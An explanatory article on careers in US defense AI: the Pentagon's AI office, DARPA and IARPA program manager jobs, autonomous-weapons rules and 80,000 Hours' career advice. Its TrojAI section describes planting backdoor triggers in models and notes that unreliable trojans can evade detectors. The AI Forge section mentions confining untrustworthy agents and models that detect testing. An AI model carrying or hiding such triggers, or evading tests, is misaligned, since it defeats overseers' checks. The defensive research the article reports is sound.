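# Careers in US defense AI: the Pentagon's AI office and program manager jobs at DARPA and IARPA

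## The Pentagon's AI office: what it does and whom it hires

Technically trained people can work on military AI, or on the research behind it, at three US government offices. The Pentagon's central AI office buys AI systems, gets them into daily use by troops and staff, and issues guidance on how the rest of the department should build and test its own. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from 2022 until November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds it for the intelligence agencies. Both pay universities, companies and laboratories to try ideas that may well fail. An employee of the Pentagon's AI office may therefore work on software that soldiers use this year, while a DARPA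 or IARPA program may take a decade to reach anyone, if it ever does. People who want to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI disagree about whether to take such jobs, and much of the disagreement is about how much influence the jobs carry.

Many recent documents and job postings call the Department of Defense the Department of War, a secondary title that an executive order gave it in September 2025. Only Congress can change the legal name.

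### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's AI office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), under the department's Chief Information Officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC had orders to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and to run its own projects in areas such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need repair.

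In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the department's second-ranking official, ordered the creation of a successor, the CDAO. It would report directly to her, the highest rank the office has held. The CDAO reached full operation in 2022. According to the trade news site DefenseScoop, it absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer's staff, a data platform called Advana and the Maven program, which uses AI to find and identify objects in imagery and video. Hicks's office gave the CDAO the lead on data and AI strategy and policy across the department, and the job of spreading proven tools.

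It lasted until August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up AI adoption. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, argued that whatever the intent, the armed forces would conclude that AI was no longer a priority. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that AI has become more prominent, and that the office no longer has to run its own business staff and can concentrate on delivering tools.

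Both men have a stake in the answer, but their views can be checked against a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, once reported to the same Under Secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence", and Congress then ordered that the unit's director report straight to the Secretary. That somewhat supports Shanahan's view. On paper, the CDAO kept all its legal duties and its primary policy oversight of how the department develops and deploys AI, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. Under the reorganization in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, the CDAO and DARPA now both report to Emil Michael, the current Under Secretary. IARPA is outside the Pentagon, under the Director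 of National Intelligence.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then told the office what to spend its time on. It assigned the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects", which the CDAO described on its website:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology firms to try new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network builds AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
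- Ender's Foundry works on simulation.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, in terms too vague to say much more.
- GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial models such as Gemini and Grok.
- Enterprise Agents does for office work roughly what Agent Network does for combat.

GenAI.mil is the furthest along. In 2026, the CDAO counted a million users and nearly 40 million prompts. It planned to have the first targeting agents for Agent Network within a year.

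The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The approach rests on five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One, "governable", requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The January strategy kept the principles, but GAO reports that Responsible AI now includes using models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also ordered on January 9 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The office therefore has more delivery work, and the guidance it maintains is more permissive toward users.

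In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", including in job titles, so anyone searching for vacancies may need both terms. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Its programs, solicitations and partnerships continue as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name changes no law and does not mean that the office works on AI beyond human level.

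The website redesign that followed matters more to an applicant. In September the site named nine leaders, including Kaleb Redden, a deputy for policy. By late November it named only Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, and Mapes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and targeting. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon has not confirmed this or published a current organization chart, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy deputy's position still exists.

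### Civil servants, appointees, contractors and clearances

Civil servants are federal employees who are hired for their qualifications and normally stay when the administration changes. Their pay usually follows or maps onto the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades, with GS-13 to GS-15 covering experienced specialists and managers. Agencies hire some civil servants into the "excepted service" under more flexible rules, but these employees have no automatic right to move into the ordinary "competitive" service.

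Political appointees hold the top posts. The President chooses the Under Secretaries, the Senate confirms them, and they normally leave when the administration ends. Contractors work for private firms that sell their services to the government. They often do similar jobs alongside government employees, but they cannot make the government's decisions or commit its money.

Many of these jobs require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. People can't apply for one on their own. An agency or contractor first picks a candidate for a job that requires a clearance, then sponsors the application. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, work, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether the person can be trusted. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top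 Secret. Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), mostly material from intelligence sources, requires additional approval. The process can take from a few months to more than a year, and the government keeps monitoring people afterward.

### The jobs

The office advertises its engineering work most warmly. *Chief AI Architect*, a 2026 CDAO recruiting page, described a job building the infrastructure for training and running models at scale and leading engineers who work alongside military users. "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability," the office told applicants. The line is relevant to anyone who hopes to shape the rules from within, but it describes one engineering job, not the whole office. The page did not list pay or a clearance level.

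The office has also hired policy staff. *CDAO - Strategy & Policy Analyst*, a posting from the Under Secretary of War for Research & Engineering, listed pay of $104,349 to $161,313, equivalent to GS-13, and required a Top Secret/SCI clearance. The analyst would evaluate the office's programs, recommend changes to its structure and procedures, help carry out department guidance and write memos for its leaders. Much of this work is closer to management consulting than to deciding what the military may do with AI. The posting gives a closing date of June 25, 2025, but it uses the name "Department of War", which the Pentagon did not adopt until that September, so the correct year is probably 2026.

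A second posting from the Under Secretary of War for Research & Engineering, for a program manager to buy generative AI, offered higher pay of $139,395 to $191,900, equivalent to GS-14 or GS-15, and also required a Top Secret/SCI clearance. Program managers at the CDAO run a product or a purchase, while those at DARPA and IARPA design research. This manager would handle purchasing from market research to contract negotiation, run a large software budget and form partnerships with leading AI companies. The post was in the Cyber Excepted Service, with a possible three-year trial period. It looks like the more consequential of the two jobs for someone with views on what the Pentagon should demand of AI vendors, although Hegseth's "any lawful use" order already settles one of the most important contract terms.

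Responsible AI staff work on both testing and policy. CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing policy and regulatory barriers. A separate Policy Branch writes and adjusts AI policy, partly by running "sandboxes", exercises in which several agencies check a proposed use of AI against existing rules and look for gaps. The military services and defense agencies, which reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, do most of the implementation. GAO found the workforce for this work inadequate and gives no salaries for it.

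Of the three advertised jobs, only the architect position may still be open. The closing dates for the other two have passed, while the architect page gave no closing date and described the formal listing as "coming soon" to USAJobs, the federal hiring site. The office also invited people to register interest in future roles. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical AI talent faster, and ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on.

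### Who decides: the rules for autonomous weapons

The CDAO formally leads on AI policy, but it does not write the rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The Under Secretary for Policy, who has a separate staff, is responsible for those rules, which are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from a human operator. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office during the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) on the day the department released it that the directive does not ban any such weapons. Every system must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. The first,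 before formal development, requires approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second, before fielding, requires approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The reviewers check, for example, that lawyers have examined the weapon and that it will break off an attack or get further input from its operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. Some systems don't need the senior review, such as supervised defenses that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

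As an adviser, the CDAO monitors the AI in these weapons, issues guidance on testing it, and helps turn the ethical principles into requirements that testers can check. It also belongs to the working group, chaired by the policy staff, that supports the reviewers. Only federal employees and active-duty service members may join that group, so a contractor at the CDAO could draft the testing guidance but not be a member. Since August 2025, the CDAO's boss has been one of the officials who approve these weapons before development. This might help the CDAO's technical advice reach a decision-maker more directly, or make the advice easier to overrule quietly; the public record doesn't show which. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the reviews to particular weapons.

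The directive is under revision. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, the directive's first fixed review schedule. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) traced much of the memorandum to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The 90-day deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

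Proposals for the update differ. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favored a modest update to the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called for a wider definition that would also cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons. Under that definition, CDAO projects such as Agent Network could themselves need the senior reviews.

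*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is looser and allows approved weapons to pick targets without further input from an operator. Congress may tighten the directive. The Senate's defense bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Horowitz was not much worried about the update itself, but thought Congress could make a difference by legislating on human judgment.

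Another center of power is forming in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026 to pull together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wants the command operating by October 2027 and plans to send the President its choice of commander by January 7. Congress still has to authorize the command. The two officials building it report directly to Hegseth, while the head of the Super Intelligence Office reports to him through Michael.

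## How program managers at DARPA and IARPA shape research

Program managers at DARPA and IARPA have a lot of say over which research their agencies pay for, but little over how the military or the intelligence agencies use AI. They propose a program, write the public call for it, choose the universities, companies and laboratories that will do the work (the "performers") with the help of a panel, and then oversee them. Other officials can stop a program at several points, and a manager may leave before the results come in.

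Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, described the job in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). She worked at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and created HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program that cost $80 million over four and a half years. The teams it funded used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, to build systems that are hard to hack. The conventional wisdom was that such proofs worked only on toy problems.

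### From pitch to handover

A new manager's first task is to win approval for a program. Many prepare with the "Heilmeier Catechism", a list of questions from George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977:

- What are you trying to do, in plain words?
- How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what would success change?
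- Which risks does the program face?
- What will it cost, and how many years does it need?
- Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

Managers also have to explain why DARPA should be the one to pay. The list has no separate question about whether success could do harm, so a manager who worries about misuse would have to raise it under "risks".

The manager then presents the idea for thirty minutes to DARPA's Tech Council, made up of the agency's leaders and the heads of its technical offices, and takes questions for another thirty. The council either approves the program or sends the manager back to rework it. This review is the strongest check on what a manager can do. DARPA's leaders report to Under Secretary Michael, but most ideas come from people below them. In 2021, Fisher put the agency's budget at about $3.5 billion a year, with roughly 100 program managers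 overseeing thousands of researchers.

After approval, the manager writes a Broad Agency Announcement, the public call for proposals. It sets out the program's goals, what the funded teams should do and how they should work together. Much of the manager's influence comes from this document, because researchers who want the money have to work on the problem as the manager has defined it. DARPA also funds some research without starting a new program. Under DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a general call open until June 2027, researchers first send an abstract and submit a full proposal only if the office invites one.

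The manager and a panel of government experts, from organizations such as the national laboratories and the National Security Agency, judge the proposals against criteria published in the call. Specialists then help put the winners under contract. During the research, the manager visits teams, checks their progress and looks for approaches that should lose funding. Technical advisers from private firms, known as SETA contractors, help with this work.

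HACMS had its main test in 2017, three years after Fisher left. Professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The hackers knew the system well and already had full control of one section of the helicopter's mission computer, but they could not break out of that section to disrupt the flight. In 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the hacking conference DEF CON to break into a small open-source aircraft from the same program over a wireless link, and nobody succeeded.

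The helicopter test was hard because the attackers started with so much access. But their failure does not prove that no attack could work. Fisher was also writing to persuade other academics to apply, so a successful example is to be expected. In *What is a Program Manager?*, DARPA tells applicants that they will work where "failure is probable".

Handover of a technology depends on the customer, which for DARPA is usually one of the military services. In *Disbelief to Doubt*, an IARPA podcast episode, former program manager Rob Rahmer defined failure as missing the targets for the final phase, but said intelligence agencies often take the technology anyway if it is much better than what they have.

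### Getting the job, and how long it lasts

Both agencies ask candidates to pitch a program before hiring them, so safety-minded applicants can find out whether an agency is interested in their idea before they give up another job. Interest doesn't guarantee approval, since at DARPA the idea still has to get past the Tech Council. The terms below come from DARPA and from an undated job posting by IARPA's parent agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

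| | DARPA | IARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Two years, extendable to four | Two years, renewable for up to one more |
| Requirements | US citizenship, security clearance | US citizenship, Top Secret/SCI clearance, advanced degree in a technical field |
| Application | Résumé, program idea that answers Heilmeier's questions, optional cover letter | Two-page résumé, two-page program idea that answers Heilmeier's questions, cover letter, four short essays |
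| Pay | "Competitive compensation", relocation support if needed | General Schedule grade, based on the person's qualifications and experience |

IARPA asks applicants to write an essay on how they would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities, with one or two named examples. Applicants must certify that they wrote their essays without AI. IARPA also wants people who already know the intelligence agencies and federal purchasing rules well, which would rule out many academics if it applied these criteria strictly. DARPA says it has no single profile in mind, and DARPA's *Program Managers* lists industry, academia, defense and government as the usual backgrounds. DARPA also takes serving military officers ranked O-4 to O-6 (major to colonel in the Army) as program managers.

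Academics can often keep their university posts because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofit employers lend staff to the government. Tufts kept paying Fisher's salary and benefits, DARPA reimbursed the university, and Fisher kept tenure. People on such loans could also spend one day a week on work for their home institution. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 4092, lets DARPA hire scientists and engineers directly. A USAJOBS posting for a federal pay specialist lists both laws among the special authorities outside ordinary civil service law.

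The terms seem to be getting shorter. In 2021 Fisher gave DARPA's maximum as six years, but it is now four. An ODNI posting that looks older offered IARPA managers three years with up to two more. Yet IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* still gives three to five years as both a manager's term and the length of a typical program. Under a three-year limit, many managers would have to hand over their program before the final tests, as Fisher did with HACMS. Applicants should check which terms IARPA is offering, because another ODNI posting for the same job has no term limit in its conditions and mentions a two-year trial period for permanent staff.

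Fisher also expected that managers would soon need to be in Arlington, Virginia, only until they had won approval for their first program. DARPA now describes the job as based in Arlington.

### How IARPA differs

IARPA's process looks much like DARPA's, except that its program managers have to involve their customers, the intelligence agencies, from the start. According to ODNI, an office director recruits the managers, coaches them through interviewing and making the case for their program, and oversees the resulting research.

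IARPA is known for turning research into scored contests. ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation), which Jason Matheny managed before becoming IARPA's director, tested ways to get accurate forecasts from large groups of people. From September 2011 to June 2015, research teams submitted daily probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. Each question had a deadline and a clear answer, so IARPA could score every team the same way. The usual measure, the Brier score, is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In its simplest form, an 80% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.04, while a 20% forecast scores 0.64.

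Five teams entered ACE. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the team beat a control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. Tetlock has an obvious interest in making his team look good, but the scoring left little room to exaggerate its results. ACE also shows that agreeing on a measure in advance gives a manager a lot of power, because it is much easier to cut a team when everyone can see it is losing.

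IARPA's position is less secure than DARPA's. It is now part of ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, and ODNI has been shrinking. In *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in July that acting intelligence chief Bill Pulte had announced a 30% staff cut. A fifth and "near final" round of dismissals was under way, but Pulte did not disclose how many people it affected. IARPA does not publish its budget, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the cut fell on its research.

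IARPA was still starting new work that summer. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) described a website where companies can offer technology to the intelligence agencies from August 1. IARPA vets the offers, and several agencies can then buy from the same submission without starting a new procurement. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) reported that the marketplace focuses especially on cybersecurity and AI security and will take submissions until July 2027. It may get tools to analysts faster, but agencies use it to buy what companies already offer, which does not require a program manager with a research idea.

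### Programs on AI safety and reliability

IARPA's TrojAI program has the fullest public record of results. A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in an AI model, for example by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until a trigger appears in its input. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but is made to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a model behaves well in testing but badly afterward, whether or not anyone intended it.

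IARPA presented the program to researchers in February 2019, started work in 2020 and planned for it to last two years. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and ways to remove trojans as well as find them. Four lead performers built the detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International. Four other organizations, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the testing. They planted trojans in some models and left others clean, then ran the detectors on models the performers had not seen. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

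*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but gets much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that would set the trojan off. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

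In a 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly. But every trojan in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable trojans had made little difference to detection. The 12-model test is small, but it suggests an attacker who accepts a trojan that sometimes fails may be able to avoid detection.

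The testers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize when a trojan was active. The best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for efforts to monitor models through their internal activity, though the testers knew which trojans they were looking for, and a real defender usually would not.

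The program did not solve the problem it set out to address. Reese and colleagues reported that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain the model is clean, and that methods for one kind of AI often fail on another. They called large language models a "security crisis". They also found that models can pick up "natural" trojans by accident, such as always linking cows with grass, and that some of the program's methods can help find these too. Reese managed the program and most of the other authors had worked on it, which makes the admissions more believable.

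BENGAL, also at IARPA, studies the weaknesses of language models in intelligence work. According to IARPA's *BENGAL*, performers work on made-up or misleading output, unreliable or poisoned sources, and leaks of sensitive information, including secrets that a user pieces together from harmless facts. The program has five lead performers, including Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their software. IARPA describes it as a two-year effort beginning in 2026, although proposals were due in February 2024. A manager whose program starts that late may have written the call for models that few people still use.

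DARPA's AI Forge is closer to the research agenda of the AI safety field. It is a joint program with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the program, so it did not begin as one manager's idea. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the research problems, which the agency worked out with eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. University teams will get access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. They will work on interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control (keeping it within its operators' intent) and robustness against attack.

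Many of the problems would be familiar to researchers at a safety nonprofit. DARPA wants secure "sandboxes" that confine an AI agent on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy. It also wants models that recognize when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for help, and tests that still work on models that have learned to recognize when they are being tested. Its reasons are partly military, because it assumes that national security needs AI that acts faster than traditional human oversight allows. NSF said that a nonprofit would run the forum, which would launch in the summer of 2026, so it is too early for results.

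Three smaller DARPA efforts also deal with reliability:

- AI Quantified (AIQ) looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do.
- SABER is building a "red team", a group that attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.
- CLARA combines machine learning with formal logic, in the hope of getting AI whose reasoning people can check, a goal not far from that of HACMS. According to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a guide from a company that serves grant applicants, each award is worth up to $2 million over two years. DARPA aimed to sign awards within 120 days of publishing the call, far faster than IARPA managed with BENGAL.

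### Programs that build military and intelligence capability

Other programs aim directly at better weapons or better spying. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) develops AI pilots for air combat in which several aircraft fight together against enemies too far away to see, and tests them on F-16 fighters. The purpose is to win the fight, but reliability matters here too because pilots and commanders will not use software they cannot trust.

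IARPA's newest programs are also mostly about capability. In April 2026 it released five AI programs: ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS and MOVES. They aim to extract useful intelligence from sources such as satellite and aerial imagery, circuit designs, language trends and online videos, according to IARPA (2026). All five are Emerging Technology Accelerators, a new type of program. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) describes them as "lean" and scoped to deliver things that intelligence agencies can use directly. Executive Gov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* reports that IARPA will pay for them through prototype agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the normal purchasing rules.

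If this becomes IARPA's usual way of working, a project like TrojAI would be harder to justify. In 2019 few intelligence agencies had an urgent need for a trojan detector, and the program spent years on a threat that was still mostly academic. A manager who wants to work on a risk from future AI systems would probably have to show that it already affects a tool some agency uses.

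## The case for taking these jobs, and the advice on getting them

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, has made a detailed case for people chiefly worried about catastrophic risks from AI to work in government. Its article *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) listed the CDAO, DARPA and IARPA among the agencies that may have significant influence on AI policy. The article is about government work in general, so not all of it applies equally well to these three offices.

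The case begins with the government's power. 80,000 Hours expected the US military to get involved in developing and using advanced AI, because it has long relied on having better technology than its rivals. In 2023 the Department of Defense had almost three million employees and an annual budget of more than $800 billion. The government can also tax companies, regulate them, sue them under antitrust law and make them put its contracts first. 80,000 Hours feared a "race to the bottom", in which companies or countries neglect safety to get ahead, and thought governments could prevent it or make it worse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that the government will pressure AI companies over how it may use their models.

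Another argument for taking these jobs is that too few people inside government understand these risks. Senior officials told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find qualified AI staff, and GAO likewise found the Pentagon's Responsible AI workforce inadequate. But 80,000 Hours thought much of the demand was probably for engineers, which matches the CDAO's own recruiting. It also said it did not know how far concern about AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This is a big gap in the argument, because a safety-minded employee who did the same things as any competent colleague would change little beyond filling a vacancy.

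80,000 Hours also argued that officials do a lot of good by stopping bad policies. Federal employees told its researchers that they were rarely responsible for something remarkably good, and had more often kept the government from adopting a policy that would have done unintended harm. At the Pentagon's AI office, this might mean catching a flaw in the testing guidance for an autonomous weapon. Program managers at DARPA and IARPA have influence more by starting research programs, as with HACMS and ACE.

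The evidence for this is thin. Most of the mid-level and senior employees could name a large success, such as starting a program worth tens of millions of dollars, but 80,000 Hours had not been able to vet their stories. When it announced the original article in 2019, 80,000 Hours said it had interviewed three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, plus several outside advisers. So the claim may rest on about half a dozen federal employees' accounts of their own work. It is also hard for anyone to check whether a harmful policy was prevented.

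### How much money one person controls

To show how much influence an official might have, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels. The article's text gives that budget as $1.2 trillion, but its results match only $1.7 trillion, the 2022 figure in a footnote. The table shows both.

| Group | People | Average per person at $1.7 trillion | Average per person at $1.2 trillion |
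|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior civil servants and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees alone | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The choice of budget matters less than the double counting, which 80,000 Hours acknowledged. The method counts the same dollar for an appointee, a senior civil servant and a junior analyst, though they cannot each control it. 80,000 Hours called the results closer to an upper bound on average influence, and guessed that they greatly overstate the influence of junior staff and understate that of senior staff. An analyst at the Pentagon's AI office is unlikely to direct anything close to $4.6 million a year.

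The figures for program managers mean more, because a manager writes the call for proposals and picks the teams. 80,000 Hours put their projects at "$10M+/yr", and the HACMS budget averaged about $18 million a year. *Launchpad*, a newsletter from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps technology experts move into government, reported in May 2026 that about 100 DARPA managers run about $4.3 billion. That comes to about $43 million each, though DARPA presumably spends some of the money on overhead. By these figures, a manager directs between two and nine times the Washington average, and the real gap is probably wider because the Washington average is so inflated.

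But all of that money goes to research. A DARPA manager with $43 million a year cannot use it to change the rules for autonomous weapons, while an official in the Under Secretary for Policy's office may be able to help change them with almost no budget. 80,000 Hours similarly argued that agreements to avoid an AI race would cost the government little.

### Twenty senior posts and 200 entrants

80,000 Hours also estimated how many people should take this path. It thought that at least 20 senior offices would be involved in decisions about advanced AI, and that each should have someone who knows the issues. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior job, 200 people need to try.

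The 10% is an assumption, and lowering it to 5% doubles the number to 400. 80,000 Hours separately estimated that the average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the civil service tier just below political appointees. But its own headcounts, about 7,000 such posts and 370,000 Washington employees, give about 2%. It did expect its readers to beat the average, especially those with degrees from top law or policy schools.

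Senior people also leave their posts. If those who succeed spend a quarter of their careers in senior posts, keeping 20 posts filled takes about 800 entrants. So there may be room for far more people than 80,000 Hours suggested, but each has a smaller chance of holding a key post when it matters.

Even if the chance of reaching a senior job is 10%, most entrants will never get one. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and expected the median person on this path to have little social impact. To have a large impact, someone needs relevant expertise, good judgment, and a job in the right office at the right time, and the problem has to be one that a single official can affect. 80,000 Hours still recommended the path because it thought the rare successes could be important enough to outweigh the rest.

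Program managers mostly skip this ladder, because DARPA hires them from outside straight into a job with a budget. DARPA has roughly 100 manager posts, so it would have to fill an average of about 17 a year under the six-year maximum that Fisher gave in 2021, or about 25 under the current four-year limit. Fisher described DARPA as "always hiring" and thought the turnover stopped managers from building empires. For someone with a strong research record, the odds may be much better than 80,000 Hours' model of a government career implies.

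### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In 2023, 80,000 Hours preferred policy jobs at leading AI companies to similarly senior jobs in Washington. It reasoned that the companies mattered more to AI development in the short term and had fewer senior people, so each had more influence. It also expected employees to learn more about AI there and to be able to move into government later. It advised people who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD program to consider technical safety research instead.

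In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* did not repeat the preference for AI companies. It suggested that the US government "may be the single most important actor" in how AI develops, and named Defense and Commerce as especially promising departments. It advised readers to look for places that control money or rules directly, or can reliably influence those that do. DARPA and IARPA meet that test mainly through the money they control, since they have little power over rules. The Super Intelligence Office has some control over both, since it buys AI systems and writes guidance, but others decide on the weapons.

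The 2025 guide also put more weight on timing. Policy often changes in short "windows" after a crisis or discovery, when officials turn to people who already have the expertise and contacts. 80,000 Hours recommended first building "career capital" (skills, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs), even in jobs unrelated to AI. It advised faster routes for readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years. The program manager job is a poor fit for those readers, because a manager who starts a program as long as HACMS in 2027 would not see it finish until the early 2030s.

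A newer career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, written before the November 2026 midterms, is less favorable to the Pentagon. It still lists Defense as relevant, but warns of "significant potential for harm" and says 80,000 Hours has not recommended many jobs there. The 2023 list of agencies therefore shouldn't be read as a current endorsement of all three offices.

### Ways in

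The main route to becoming a program manager is a research career. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, most managers have PhDs, but some have only a bachelor's or associate's degree. Tristan Tager, a current DARPA manager with a bachelor's degree in mathematics, co-founded a company that built AI perception systems for the military. People with little management experience can also get the job. Ranka, a scientist who came to DARPA from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2008, recalled in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* having hardly managed anyone before then.

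Horizon recommends developing a program idea well before applying. The idea should promise a breakthrough within about two to five years, face obstacles that are hard but not impossible, and address a problem that few others are working on. A former DARPA manager told Horizon that an idea is not right for DARPA if you cannot defend it with papers from the past five years. Candidates also need to know researchers who could do the work. They can meet researchers and agency staff at "Proposers' Days", where managers explain new programs to possible applicants for funding.

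People can get an inside view before taking one of these jobs by working for a performer on a DARPA or IARPA program, or as a SETA contractor. 80,000 Hours called SETA work a common stepping stone to becoming a program manager. DARPA's *Government contractors* describes contractors whose work often spans several programs or offices. In a DARPA video on DVIDS, the military's media site, a manager who had spent a few years as a SETA contractor compared the job to being a "technical Sherpa" who guides managers through contracting, new ideas and the handover of technology.

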